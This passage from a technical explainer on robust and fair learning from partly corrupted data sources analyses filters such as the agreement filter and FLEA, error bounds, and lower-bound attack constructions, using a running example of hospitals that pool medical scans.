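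Konstantinov and colleagues believe that the fourth root comes from their method of proof and not from the problem. Part of it does, because the logarithm of the number of honest sets is at most αN · ln(e/α), and using this bound in their proof replaces the fourth root with a square root, apart from logarithmic factors. At α = 0.01, the square root is 0.1.

The size of the class also affects both terms. For an infinite class of binary classifiers, one can measure size by the VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold classifiers on a line have v = 1, because they cannot label the lower of two points positive and the upper one negative. The rate against the fixed-set adversary becomes roughly √(v/(km)) + α√(v/m), so a richer class also increases the error that corruption adds.

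*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) shows that a learner with enough sources can avoid this extra error. For binary classification with α up to 0.4, its method has excess risk of order α√(log(1/α)/m), which doesn't depend on the VC dimension v. The number of sources needed does depend on v, and is of order (v · log(m/α) + log(1/δ))/α².

The method considers one set of labelled examples at a time, such as the positive cases that a particular model labels negative. It calculates the share of each source's data that falls in this set and takes the median across all sources. Sources far from the median receive a score that grows with the square of their deviation. The method then removes sources until no set has a high total score.

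This avoids the dependence on v because, for any one set, most honest sources are close to the median, and a few can be far from it without causing much trouble. The agreement filter instead needs a threshold large enough to cover every honest source and every model at once.

The better rate is of little use to a group of ten hospitals because it requires many more sources. With v = 10, m = 1,000 and α = 0.2, the required number is above 2,000 before multiplying by a constant that Jain and Orlitsky do not specify. Crowdsourcing platforms could have that many contributors, but the general algorithm is computationally inefficient. Jain and Orlitsky give an efficient version for classifiers that use a single numerical feature and label a limited number of intervals positive.

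### Does an honest hospital gain from sharing?

Konstantinov and colleagues conclude from the rate that any honest party benefits from contributing its data, even if some other parties are malicious. The rate supports this when α is small and there are many sources, because 1/√(km) + α/√m is then much smaller than 1/√m. A hospital deciding whether to join also has to consider the constants the rate leaves out.

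An honest hospital that trains only on its own 1,000 scans has a bound of 0.146 at the same δ = 0.05. The table shows what the filter guarantees if the hospital joins the other nine. The middle column uses the exact weights k/|T| from the proof and assumes the worst case, in which the filter accepts every hospital.

| Corrupted hospitals | Theorem, fixed-set adversary | With exact weights, fixed-set adversary | Theorem, flexible-set adversary |
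|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.141 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 0.188 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.235 | 0.272 |

With one corrupted hospital, joining lowers the bound from 0.146 to 0.100. With two, the bound is 0.152, about 4% worse than for training alone. Collecting more scans at every hospital wouldn't change this comparison, because both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√m.

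The result for two corrupted hospitals is so close that small details can reverse it. The exact weights give 0.141, so joining is slightly better. Using a billion models instead of a thousand also reverses the result, with a bound of 0.220 for sharing and 0.221 for training alone. With three or four corrupted hospitals, every column is well above 0.146.

For larger collaborations, the theorem shows no benefit once a third of the sources are corrupted. At α = 1/3, the term 6α · s(m) equals 2s(m), which exceeds the bound for training alone regardless of how many sources or samples are added. Between one third and one half, the theorem still guarantees that the learner approaches the best model as m grows, but not that an honest party would do better with the shared model than with its own.

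The constants are larger for infinite classes. Konstantinov and colleagues state a version of the theorem in terms of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. Even if this complexity were zero, their bound would be 0.31 for the ten hospitals with two corrupted, and 0.26 for one hospital alone.

All these figures are upper bounds, so 0.152 does not mean that sharing would do harm. The excess risk would reach that bound only if the attacker's data passed the filter and misled the learner as much as possible, and chance errors in the honest data also favoured the attacker. If the filter rejects both corrupted hospitals, the excess risk is at most 0.053. The bound for training alone is just as pessimistic. The theorem establishes that honest parties gain from sharing when α is small. For a particular group of hospitals with a fifth corrupted, the bounds are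 too close to show whether sharing is better than training alone.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem and its use in practice depend on seven premises:

- **Honest sources are in the majority.** If five honest hospitals and five corrupted ones form two groups that are far apart, nobody has five neighbours and the filter accepts no hospital at all. A colluding majority does even better, as noted earlier, because the filter accepts it. Iofinova and colleagues note that the problem is impossible to solve in general once half or more of the sources are harmful.

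- **All honest sources draw from the same distribution.** Without this premise, the proof cannot show that honest sources pass. A hospital with unusual patients may be more than 0.165 away from all the others, and the filter would then reject it as if it were corrupted. Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, considers honest sources that see different inputs but agree on how to label them. Learning one shared model is then impossible in general, because the learner cannot distinguish truthful users from adversarial ones.

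- **Each source has many samples relative to the size of the class.** With 1,000 models and 27 or fewer scans per hospital, the threshold is above 1. No discrepancy can exceed 1, so every hospital passes. For the network with a million parameters discussed earlier, the same formula gives a threshold of almost 300 at 1,000 scans per hospital. Konstantinov (2022), in *Robustness and Fairness in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, describes the filter as largely impractical because its worst-case thresholds often fail to detect malicious sources. Iofinova and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a rule based on quantiles of the measured distances.

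- **The learner can compute the discrepancies and minimise empirical risk.** Both tasks are hard for many classes, as the previous section explained for linear classifiers. If a surrogate method underestimates the distances, the limit of 3s(m) on the effect of an accepted corrupted source no longer holds.

- **The learner has access to the data.** It must be able to compare all the datasets and then train on those same datasets. Konstantinov points out that privacy rules or communication costs may prevent a central learner from collecting them.

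- **The aim is low average risk.** Consider again the attacker who replaces 40 scans at each of two hospitals. Suppose all 80 false scans imitate a rare machine that produced only eight of the honest scans, and all show tumours with the label "healthy". The filter can accept both hospitals and the bound on average risk can hold, while the model learns to miss tumours in scans from that machine.

- **The sources are really distinct.** The filter counts datasets, so an attacker who can register hospitals that do not exist can create his own majority. Against eight honest hospitals, nine invented ones would be enough. Honest sources must also be independent of each other. If two hospitals submit scans of the same patients, the pool contains fewer independent samples than km, and the term 2s(km) is too optimistic.

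## A practical filter, and fairness as a second target

The agreement filter rejects a source only if its distance to most others is larger than chance could plausibly explain. Iofinova and colleagues object that such a cautious threshold removes only sources that are certain to be manipulated, so the filter needs more data than most learners have. To test it on linear classifiers, they used this version of the threshold, where v is the VC dimension:

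t = √( (8v · ln(2em/v) + 8 · ln(8N/δ)) / m )

One of their datasets, a survey of drug use, has 12 features, so v = 13. When it is split among five sources, each has about 300 people, and with δ = 0.1 the threshold is about 1.35. No discrepancy can exceed 1, so every source passes, even one with all its labels flipped. Only one of their datasets was large enough to bring the threshold well below 1.

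### Ranking the sources

Their method, FLEA, has no fixed threshold. It ranks the sources and keeps slightly more than half:

1. For every pair of sources i and j, compute a dissimilarity score Dᵢⱼ. This is the discrepancy plus two measures related to fairness, which are defined below. A source's score with itself is 0.
2. For each source i, sort its N scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position βN. This is the β-quantile, qᵢ.
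3. Sort the N values of qᵢ and take their β-quantile in the same way.
4. Accept every source whose qᵢ is no larger than that value, pool the accepted data and train on it.

Iofinova and colleagues set β to 1/2 + 1/N if N is even and 1/2 + 1/(2N) if N is odd. This makes βN the smallest whole number above N/2, which is six when there are ten hospitals and three when there are five.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C are honest, and an attacker submits the same invented data from X and Y:

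| | A | B | C | X | Y | qᵢ (third smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.08 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| X | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

X and Y match each other perfectly, but that gives each of them only two small scores, and their third score has to come from an honest hospital. The third-smallest value in the last column is 0.10, so the filter accepts A, B and C.

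The learner doesn't need to know k to use the filter. If honest sources are in the majority, there are at least βN of them, and each has at least βN small scores, counting its score with itself. A corrupted source that is far from all the honest ones has at most N − k small scores, which is fewer than βN. The absolute size of the scores doesn't matter. If smaller samples doubled the distances between A, B and C, the filter would still choose the same three hospitals.

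However, the filter discards nearly half the sources even when all of them are honest. If all ten hospitals in the running example are honest, it keeps six (barring ties) and throws away 4,000 good scans. Even if those six were chosen at random, the bound on excess risk would rise from 4.6 to 5.9 percentage points. A learner who knows that at most two hospitals are corrupted can set β to 0.8 and keep eight. But if β is larger than k/N, the filter must keep some corrupted sources.

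Ranking also lets an attacker push out honest hospitals, which he could not do with the agreement filter. If he can see the honest data, he can build a dataset close to the honest average, which makes it closer to each honest hospital's data than those hospitals' datasets are to one another. Two corrupted hospitals could then take two of the six places and supply a third of the training data instead of a fifth. But data this close to the honest average does little harm to average accuracy.

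### Accurate but unfair

A model that decides who gets a loan, a job or a place in a medical programme may have to be fair as well as accurate. FLEA uses a simple definition of fairness called demographic parity, under which a model should give positive decisions to the same share of people in each group. For two groups, marked by a protected attribute a such as gender, the violation is:

Γ(h) = P(h(x) = 1 | a = 0) − P(h(x) = 1 | a = 1)

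Suppose the five hospitals also train a model to choose patients for a follow-up programme. At each hospital, 40 of 1,000 patients belong to a minority. One rule in H selects everyone with at least three earlier visits. Half of the majority patients qualify but none of the minority patients do, so Γ = 0.5. The attacker changes the records of the 40 minority patients at each of X and Y to show five visits each. On the altered data, the rule selects all the minority patients, so Γ = −0.5.

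These edits change no model's error rate at either hospital by more than 0.04, so a filter based on accuracy can easily treat the change as chance variation. But 80 of the 200 minority records in the pooled data are now false. The rule seems to select 40% of minority patients and 50% of the others, so a learner that tries to enforce parity measures a gap of 10 percentage points when the real gap is 50.

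To detect such changes, Iofinova and colleagues define the disparity, which replaces the empirical risk in the discrepancy with the violation Γ measured on each dataset:

disp(S₁, S₂) = sup over h in H of | Γ₁(h) − Γ₂(h) |

The disparity between hospital X's original and altered records is at least 1. The largest possible disparity is 2, because Γ ranges from −1 to 1. As with the discrepancy, the learner can estimate the disparity by training a classifier. Here the classifier is trained to predict *a* on S₁ and 1 − *a* on S₂, with weights that make both groups count equally, so that it is as unfair as possible in opposite directions on the two sets.

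The third part of the score is the disbalance, the difference between the two datasets' shares of people with a = 1. It matters because pooling fair sources can produce unfair data. Suppose one source has 90 men and 10 women, and a model selects 90% of each group. Another has 10 men and 90 women, and the model selects 10% of each group. Each source has a gap of zero, but in the pooled data the model selects 82% of men and 18% of women. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026), a study of fairness attacks on federated learning, gives a more extreme example for equal opportunity, which compares only people who deserve a positive decision. Every source has a gap of zero, but the pooled data has a gap of 0.98.

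Attacks on federated learning can make a model less fair while barely changing its accuracy. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, trained a hostile participant's model to predict well while treating men and women as differently as possible. The server used a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. On US census data, accuracy stayed at about 72%, while the demographic parity gap grew from 0.375 to 0.414 with one hostile participant and to 0.432 with two. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, found a larger effect when a fifth of the participants were hostile and the server took the median of each parameter. Accuracy in predicting whether defendants would reoffend fell only from 65.8% to 65.7%, but the gap rose from 0.133 to 0.198.

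### The guarantee and its price

FLEA's theorem covers both accuracy and fairness. Suppose H has a finite VC dimension, a majority of sources are honest and draw from the same distribution, and β is above 1/2 but no larger than k/N. Let T be the set of accepted sources. If m is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in H satisfies:

|R̂_T(h) − R(h)| ≤ Õ(1/√m)  and  |Γ_T(h) − Γ(h)| ≤ Õ(1/√m)

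Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Under this bound, a model that is accurate and fair on the accepted data will be nearly as accurate and fair on new cases, whatever the attacker submitted. This depends on filtering the sources before merging them. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) cites Konstantinov and Lampert's result that, with a single corrupted dataset, learning under fairness constraints is much less robust than ordinary learning. It also shows that randomised classifiers avoid some of the damage.

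As with the agreement filter, the proof shows that each accepted source must be close to an honest one. But it bounds the error of each accepted source separately, so the bound does not improve when more honest sources join. The bound's constants are also very large. For ten hospitals with v = 10, δ = 0.05 and a smaller group that makes up 30% of patients, the bound on the gap between risk and empirical risk falls below 1 only at about 14 million patients per hospital. FLEA does not use these constants to select sources, so it may work with far less data, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

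The theorem also allows honest sources to differ. If each honest source's distribution is within η of the target distribution in total variation, both overall and within each group, the two bounds gain a term of order η. Iofinova and colleagues believe that this term is unavoidable. In their example, the correct label switches from negative to positive at 0.5, but in one source it switches at 0.5 + η. The best classifier for that source is wrong on a fraction η of the target distribution.

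The theorem requires 18η to be less than the smaller group's share of the population. With a share of 30%, η must be below 0.017. This is a strict condition, because total variation also counts differences that have no effect on learning.

FLEA trains two classifiers for every pair of sources, one for the discrepancy and one for the disparity. If training on t examples takes time F(t), the total training time is of order N² · F(2m) + F(km). FLEA would train 90 comparison classifiers for ten hospitals and about a million for 1,000 sources. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that randomisation could reduce this computation, but leave it to future work.

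### How well it works

Iofinova and colleagues tested FLEA on four standard datasets, with gender as the protected attribute: Adult (48,842 census records, used to predict income), COMPAS (6,171 criminal defendants, used to predict reoffending), the drug survey (1,885 people) and German credit (1,000 loan applicants). The researchers randomly split each training set into 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 equal sources and manipulated just under half of them.

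One of the eleven manipulations left the data unchanged. Others flipped the labels, the protected attribute or both, overwrote one with the other, or added misleading examples near chosen points. The models were logistic regressions trained with a penalty for unfairness.

The table gives accuracy and fairness in percent for five sources, two of them manipulated. Fairness is 100 minus the demographic parity gap in percentage points. Each figure is the worst over all eleven manipulations. The oracle is a learner trained only on the clean sources.

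| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Drugs | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 66.2 / 77.6 | 63.1 / 78.9 | 60.0 / 72.3 | 58.0 / 78.7 |
| Agreement filter | 69.3 / 77.6 | 63.1 / 78.9 | 60.0 / 72.3 | 58.0 / 78.7 |
| One model per source, majority vote | 69.9 / 90.9 | 64.9 / 87.1 | 61.0 / 66.8 | 61.9 / 62.3 |
| Quantile rule, discrepancy only | 70.3 / 89.2 | 66.0 / 90.2 | 64.3 / 86.4 | 66.2 / 92.5 |
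| FLEA | 70.2 / 97.9 | 65.9 / 94.5 | 64.3 / 92.6 | 65.9 / 93.4 |
| Oracle | 70.3 / 98.2 | 66.2 / 96.2 | 64.4 / 93.6 | 67.3 / 94.4 |

The agreement filter made no difference on the three smaller datasets, where its threshold was too high to reject anything. Replacing the threshold with the quantile rule, while still comparing sources only by discrepancy, produced essentially all of FLEA's gain in accuracy and more than half of its gain in fairness on every dataset. Adding the fairness measures helped most on Adult, where they raised fairness from 89.2% to 97.9%. Adding either disparity or disbalance to discrepancy gave the full gain there, but disparity contributed more on COMPAS and the drug survey. Leaving out only disbalance never changed a result by more than the variation between repeated runs.

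Two other baselines, which change the training loss instead of removing sources, often did worse than no protection. However, one was designed for a less demanding kind of corruption, and the other for different notions of fairness and robustness.

In a second experiment, the sources differed even before any manipulation. Iofinova and colleagues divided US census data by state into 51 sources of up to 10,000 people each and manipulated 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of them. When 20 or fewer sources were manipulated, FLEA's accuracy was at least 75.3% and its fairness at least 99.4%, practically the same as the oracle's.

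With 25 sources manipulated, FLEA fell to 74.0% accuracy and 94.2% fairness, against 75.1% and 99.6% for the oracle. The unfiltered learner reached only 58.2% and 73.9%. FLEA accepts 26 sources, and here exactly 26 are clean, so each time it ranks a clean source too low, it accepts a manipulated one. Iofinova and colleagues suspect that differences between states and noise in the scores together cause such mistakes.

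None of the eleven manipulations was designed to evade FLEA, so the results are better evidence about broken or carelessly manipulated sources than about an attacker who knows its rule and keeps changes just small enough to pass.

### Beyond linear models

FLEA was further from the oracle when Iofinova and colleagues used boosted decision trees and a different method of enforcing fairness. On German credit, it reached 64.5% accuracy and 84.4% fairness, while the oracle reached 69.0% and 92.8%. But on Adult, the largest of the four datasets, it came within about one percentage point of the oracle on both measures. The agreement filter did nearly as well as FLEA there, with 77.5% accuracy and 90.9% fairness compared with 77.9% and 92.1%, so a fixed threshold can work when each source is large enough.

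Later studies of fairness attacks have used small neural networks, but with different defences. Li and colleagues' GuardFed scores each participant's update for accuracy and fairness, using a small clean dataset held by the server and extended with synthetic examples. Under the attack that raised the fairness gap to 0.198 under median aggregation, GuardFed kept it at 0.067 with an accuracy of 65.8%.

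Trivedi and colleagues give participants with unfair models less weight instead of excluding them. In a test with three participants on Taiwanese credit data, this cut the attacker's share of the average from 21% to 5%. But the method relies on participants to report their own unfairness honestly. It also gave honest participants no fairness benefit on the Adult dataset, because their models were already so unfair that the attacker's did not stand out.

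## What no defence can achieve

Both filters leave an error that does not vanish as more sources join. Part of it may come from the algorithms or from loose proofs, but lower bounds show that some is unavoidable. A lower bound describes an attack that succeeds against every possible learner, even one with unlimited computing time.

### One dataset with no source labels

Suppose the ten hospitals' scans arrive as a single file of 10,000, with no record of where each scan came from, and an attacker has changed a fifth of them. The share of corrupted samples, α, is then 0.2. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz proved in 2002, in a result cited by Konstantinov and colleagues, that no learner can get its risk below 2α, or 40% in this case, with probability above one half. This holds for any amount of data, even if some model in H is perfect.

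*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) explains the proof, which uses a single input that occurs very often. Suppose 40% of patients have identical scans, and H contains two models that disagree only on whether such a scan shows a tumour. Whether it does or not, the attacker gives half of these scans the wrong label. This changes 20% of the data, and the learner sees the identical scans split evenly between "tumour" and "healthy". A classifier that gives all of them the same answer is wrong for 40% of patients in one of the two cases.

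This attacker chooses which samples to overwrite. In an earlier model, which Kearns and Li studied in 1993, each sample comes under his control at random with probability α. He can still insert false examples, but he can't pick which honest ones disappear. The error floor is then α/(1 − α), or 25% when α is 20%. If 25% of patients share an input, their honest records make up 20% of the file after the attacker has taken his share, and his own 20% is just enough to cancel them.

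Both floors apply to deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same input. A classifier that flips a coin for each disputed scan is wrong on half of them whichever model is true, so its error is 20% instead of 40%. Blanc worked out the lowest error that randomised classifiers can guarantee:

| Attacker and learner | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Chance picks the corrupted samples | α/(1 − α) = 25% | α/(2(1 − α)) = 12.5% |
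| Attacker picks them, learner does not know the distribution of inputs | 2α = 40% | 3α/2 = 30% |
| Attacker picks them, learner knows the distribution of inputs | 2α = 40% | α = 20% |

With enough data, a learner can get as close to these figures as it likes, but not below them.

For the last row, a clean sample of unlabelled inputs is enough. In the hospital example, these could be scans of known origin that no radiologist has read. The sample shows how common each kind of scan should be, so the learner can detect when some kinds are too common in the file. For each model in H, Blanc's method estimates the share of samples the attacker must have changed if that model were correct, counting both labels that contradict the model and inputs that are suspiciously common. It then looks for one randomised classifier that disagrees with each model by no more than that model's estimate. For the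 true model the estimate is at most about α, so the classifier's error is also at most about α.

Blanc gave no efficient algorithm for this case. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives one that runs in polynomial time if the learner has a subroutine for empirical risk minimisation. For some problems, such as linear classifiers on Gaussian data, they avoid the subroutine, but the running time grows steeply with the accuracy required.

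If an attacker can overwrite a share α of the training data, plain empirical risk minimisation guarantees only that the error is at most 2α. The true model contradicts at most a share α of the poisoned data, so the model with the lowest empirical risk does too. But all of those contradictions may fall on the remaining honest samples, and the model may also be wrong on every honest sample that the attacker overwrote, which brings the total to 2α.

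The 2α floor depends on one input being repeated many times, which is unrealistic for medical scans. Blanc shows that when no input is common, a learner can turn a randomised classifier into a deterministic one with about the same error. So the lower figures in the table are the relevant ones for most image data. These errors still don't shrink with more data, and an error of 20% would make a tumour classifier useless.

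### Why pooling first fails

An attacker who controls two whole hospitals has less freedom than one who can pick any 2,000 scans. One might expect this restriction to be what makes robust learning possible with several sources. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that it is not enough. Suppose a learner merges all the data and then applies any method for a single dataset, however robust. For any class with two models that agree on one input and disagree on another, there is a distribution on which some model is perfect, and a fixed-set adversary for which:

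P( R(ĥ) > α/(8(1 − α)) ) > 1/20

At α = 0.2, this risk is 0.031. It does not depend on m or N.

The proof uses a distribution with only two kinds of scan. The two models agree on the common scan and disagree on the rare one, which occurs with probability α/(2(1 − α)), or 12.5% in the hospital example. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker counts the rare scans in the eight honest hospitals. Call the number C. On average it is 1,000, so his own 2,000 scans are almost certainly enough to match it.
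2. He submits C copies of the rare scan with the wrong label.
3. He fills the rest of his two datasets with correctly labelled common scans.

The merged file now contains C rare scans labelled "tumour" and C labelled "healthy". It would be identical if the other model were true, so the learner's answer can't depend on which model is true. The learner's errors on the rare scan in the two cases add up to 12.5%, so in at least one case the average error is at least 6.25%. The probability statement above follows by a short calculation.

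The constants are conservative. If the rare scan made up 24% of patients, the honest hospitals would hold about 1,920 such patients, and the attacker could match that number about 98% of the time. A deterministic learner that merges the data would then have an error of at least 24% in nearly half of all runs, for one of the two possible truths. This is close to Kearns and Li's 25% lower bound, so a learner that discards the source labels gains almost nothing from the attacker being confined to two hospitals.

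The labels make the attack easy to detect. Each honest hospital has about 125 rare scans, all with the same label. If the attacker divides his 1,000 false scans evenly, each corrupted hospital has 500 with the opposite label. The true model makes no errors at the honest hospitals and gets half the scans wrong at the corrupted ones, so the discrepancy is at least 0.5, far above the agreement filter's threshold of 0.165.

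### Why many small sources are not enough

Source labels do not remove every limit. A second theorem of Konstantinov and colleagues covers all learners, including those that compare sources. For the same kind of class, some distribution and some fixed-set adversary give:

P( R(ĥ) > α/(8m) ) > 1/20

Again, some model in H has zero risk. The bound does not depend on the number of sources N, so if α and m stay fixed, no learner can approach zero risk by adding more sources.

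The attacker now exploits a scan so rare that most hospitals have no example of it. Its probability is α/(2m), or one in 10,000 in the running example, so it appears once on average across the ten hospitals' data. With constant probability, at most two of them have it. For each honest hospital that has the scan, the attacker copies the complete dataset, changes only the rare scan's label, and submits the copy as the data of one of his own hospitals. If he has a hospital left over, he fills it with common scans.

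Every dataset with the rare scan labelled "tumour" now has a twin that labels it "healthy". Someone who sees all ten datasets, and knows which scans belong to each, cannot tell which dataset in each pair is genuine. The attack also works with 10,000 hospitals of 1,000 scans each. About 1,000 hospitals would hold the rare scan, and an attacker who controls a fifth of all the hospitals would have 2,000 in which to place the twins.

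This attack fails for any particular scan when the datasets are larger. If each hospital had 100,000 scans instead of 1,000, almost every honest hospital would have several examples of a one-in-10,000 case. The attacker would need a false twin for each of those hospitals, but he controls only a minority of all the hospitals.

For a fixed α, achieving lower risk therefore requires more samples per source. If instead the number of corrupted sources stays fixed while honest ones join, α falls in proportion to 1/N. The bound is then of order 1/(Nm), the same as for learning without an attacker.

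The bound is very small for the ten hospitals. At α = 0.2 and m = 1,000 it is 0.000025, or one error in 40,000 patients. Konstantinov and colleagues also give a version for problems where no model is perfect and the VC dimension v is at least 2:

√( v/(1280Nm) ) + α/(16m)

A class of 1,000 models has a VC dimension of at most 9, so the lower bound for the hospitals is no more than 0.00085. The upper bound for the agreement filter was 0.152, about 180 times larger. Some of this difference comes from constants, but the two bounds also shrink at different rates. Halving the corruption term takes twice as many samples per source in the lower bound and four times as many in the upper bound.

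### Learning from untrusted batches

A related problem shows which of the two rates is closer to the truth. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) considers a company that wants to learn from millions of phones which words people type after a given phrase. No single phone has enough text, and some users may try to manipulate the suggestions. Each phone supplies a batch of m samples, and a fraction α of the batches is corrupt. The aim is to estimate the word probabilities, not to train a classifier.

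If an attacker could change any fraction α of the individual samples, the total variation error could be as large as α/2, however many samples there were. With whole batches, Qiao and Valiant prove that the unavoidable error is much smaller:

α / (2√(2m))

For α = 0.2 and m = 1,000, the limit is 0.0022 instead of 0.1, and it holds even with infinitely many batches. If the honest users' distributions can be up to η away from the target, the limit rises by η.

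The proof compares two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.4978 and 0.5022, and each batch contains 1,000 tosses. An honest batch averages about 498 heads with the first coin and 502 with the second, but chance typically moves the count by about 16, so one batch is weak evidence about which coin produced it. More precisely, the total variation distance between the two batch distributions is at most 0.2.

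The attacker controls a fifth of the batches, which is enough to hide this difference. If the first coin is the real one, the attacker submits the kinds of batches that the second coin would produce more often, and vice versa. Qiao and Valiant show that the attacker can choose these batches so that the overall mixture is identical in both cases. The two coins differ by α/√(2m), so any estimate is wrong by at least half that for one of them.

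Their algorithm matches the limit up to a constant factor, but only for α below 1/900. For every possible set of words, it counts how many samples from each batch fall in the set. For honest batches these counts follow a binomial distribution, so the algorithm searches for probabilities whose binomial distributions are close to the observed counts. With n words there are 2ⁿ sets, or about 10³⁰ for 100 words.

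*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for α up to 0.4. The algorithm scores batches by their distance from the median, as Jain and Orlitsky's later classification method does, and deletes them at random with probabilities proportional to their scores. Each deleted batch is corrupt with probability at least 95%. The error is of order α√(log(1/α)/m), which exceeds the limit only by a constant and a logarithmic factor.

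The proven bound has a large constant. For α = 0.2 and m = 1,000, it allows a total variation error of about 0.40, far above the limit of 0.0022. In simulations with up to 49% of batches corrupt, however, the algorithm did nearly as well as one that used only the uncorrupted batches.

### Does this settle the rate for classification?

The two coins can be turned into a classification problem. Suppose all scans look alike, and either 50.22% or 49.78% of them show a tumour. The better model always answers "tumour" in the first case and "healthy" in the second. With many hospitals, an attacker who controls a fifth of them can make the two cases indistinguishable, exactly as he did with the coins. In at least one case, a learner that has to give a fixed answer picks the worse one at least half the time. Its excess risk is then the difference between the two error rates:

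α/√(2m) = 0.0045

When the same input can have different labels, the unavoidable error is therefore of order α/√m, not α/m. The argument works for any class with two models that disagree on some input.

Jain and Orlitsky describe their upper bound for classification, of order α√(log(1/α)/m), as optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the coin argument confirms this. The extra factor √(log(1/α)) is only about 1.3 at α = 0.2. With noisy labels and enough sources, the upper and lower bounds therefore agree on the rate up to this factor.

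The gap remains when some model in H is perfect. Each input then has only one correct label, so the coin argument no longer applies, and these results place the unavoidable error between α/m and α/√m. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a result by Qiao that narrows this range for some classes, where the excess risk can be of order αv/m.

The agreement filter's corruption term, α√(v/m), has the right dependence on m but an extra factor of √v. If this factor came from a loose proof, a tighter one might remove it without changing the filter.

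### The cost of scoring sources one by one

Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, study this question for a simpler task, estimating an average. Each honest source has m vectors with d coordinates, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean θ and the same unit variance in every coordinate. The learner wants an estimate close to θ in ordinary Euclidean distance. The best possible error is at least of order

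√(d/(Nm)) + α/√m

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual sampling error, and the corruption term does not depend on d.

Their negative result covers every rule that gives each source a score, drops the sources with the worst scores and averages the rest. If such a rule keeps one source, it must also keep all sources with an equal or better score. The agreement filter is one of their examples, with the number of distant sources as the score. Two others score sources by their distance from a clean reference dataset. For any rule of this kind, some attack causes an error of at least

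α√(d/m) / (8√5)

with probability at least 1/4. The corruption term is thus larger by a factor of order √d.

The adversary finds the honest source with the best score and submits exact copies of its data from every source he controls. The copies have the same score as the original, so the rule must keep them if it keeps any honest source. The rule then counts that dataset αN + 1 times. The mean of a single dataset typically misses θ by √(d/m), and this error has a weight of at least α in the final average.

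Suppose there are 1,000 sources with 1,000 vectors each, d is 1,000 and a fifth of the sources are corrupted. Each source's mean is about 1 away from θ. Averaging the 800 honest sources reduces the error to about 0.035, because their errors point in different directions and largely cancel. If the rule keeps all the sources, the 200 copies raise the error to about 0.2.

The copied data are genuine, so no single source looks suspicious. The attack is visible only because 201 sources deviate from the average of the others in the same direction. A rule that checks one direction at a time can detect this, which is how the methods of Jain and Orlitsky avoid the penalty. A search for duplicate files would also catch exact copies, but the attacker could submit different vectors with the same average and spread if the defence's score depends only on those two quantities. Tian and colleagues also propose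 a method that avoids the factor √d.

The theorem has conditions that limit its reach:

- **The dimension must be at least the number of sources.** A further condition raises the minimum to 219 dimensions for ten sources.
- **The true mean must not be too close to zero.** Otherwise a rule that rejects everyone and answers "zero" could be right by luck.
- **The attack itself matters only when there are many sources.** If α is below 2√(5/N), the proof relies on ordinary sampling error, which is already larger than the stated bound. At α = 0.2, copying starts to matter in the proof at 500 sources.

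The first condition also makes the penalty look larger than it is. When d is at least N, the sampling error √(d/(Nm)) is always greater than α/√m. Relative to the whole lower bound, the attack therefore increases the error by a factor of at most about α√N. In the example with 1,000 sources, this factor is 6.3, whereas √d is 32.

The agreement filter can do worse than this, because the attack on it doesn't need d to be at least N. The filter keeps all honest sources with high probability, so it also keeps the copies. With 100,000 sources in the same example, the sampling error would fall to about 0.003, but the copies would still cause an error of about 0.2.

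### From averages to classifiers

The theorem concerns distances between vectors and does not directly bound a classifier's excess risk. But the copying attack also works against the agreement filter in a simple classification problem. Suppose there are ten equally common types of scan, and 51% of each type show a tumour. The class H contains every way of assigning one answer to each type, so v = 10. Many hospitals take part, each with about 100 scans of each type. The attacker controls a fifth of the hospitals and copies one honest hospital's data into each of them.

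In the copied data, the share of tumours among scans of a given type differs from 51% by about five percentage points by chance. The copies make up a fifth of the pool, so they shift the pooled share by about one point. For roughly one type in six, this pushes the pooled share below 50%, so the learner chooses "healthy". Each such mistake adds two points to the error rate for that type, so the average excess risk is about 0.3 points.

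With v types instead of ten, each hospital has only m/v scans of each, and the chance differences grow with √v. If the true share of tumours is always about as close to 50% as these differences allow, the excess risk is of order α√(v/m), which is the corruption term in the filter's upper bound. For classes of this kind, the factor √v is therefore a weakness of the filter itself, and no sharper proof can remove it.

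The harm arises only when labels are noisy. If every scan of a given type had the same correct label, the copied hospital's labels would all be right, and counting that hospital many times would do no damage. The harm is also modest for simple classes. At v = 10, the loss is 0.3 points, less than the 0.45 points an attacker can force on any learner in the coin example.

The result on averages applies more directly to federated learning, where the server combines updates that have one coordinate per model parameter. A network with a million parameters has far more coordinates than there are likely to be hospitals taking part. Tian and colleagues prove the same α√(d/m) penalty for a broad family of methods that pull each source's estimate towards a shared centre. They argue that the penalty also applies to the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median, two common ways of combining updates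 without dropping any participant.

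## Starting from data known to be clean

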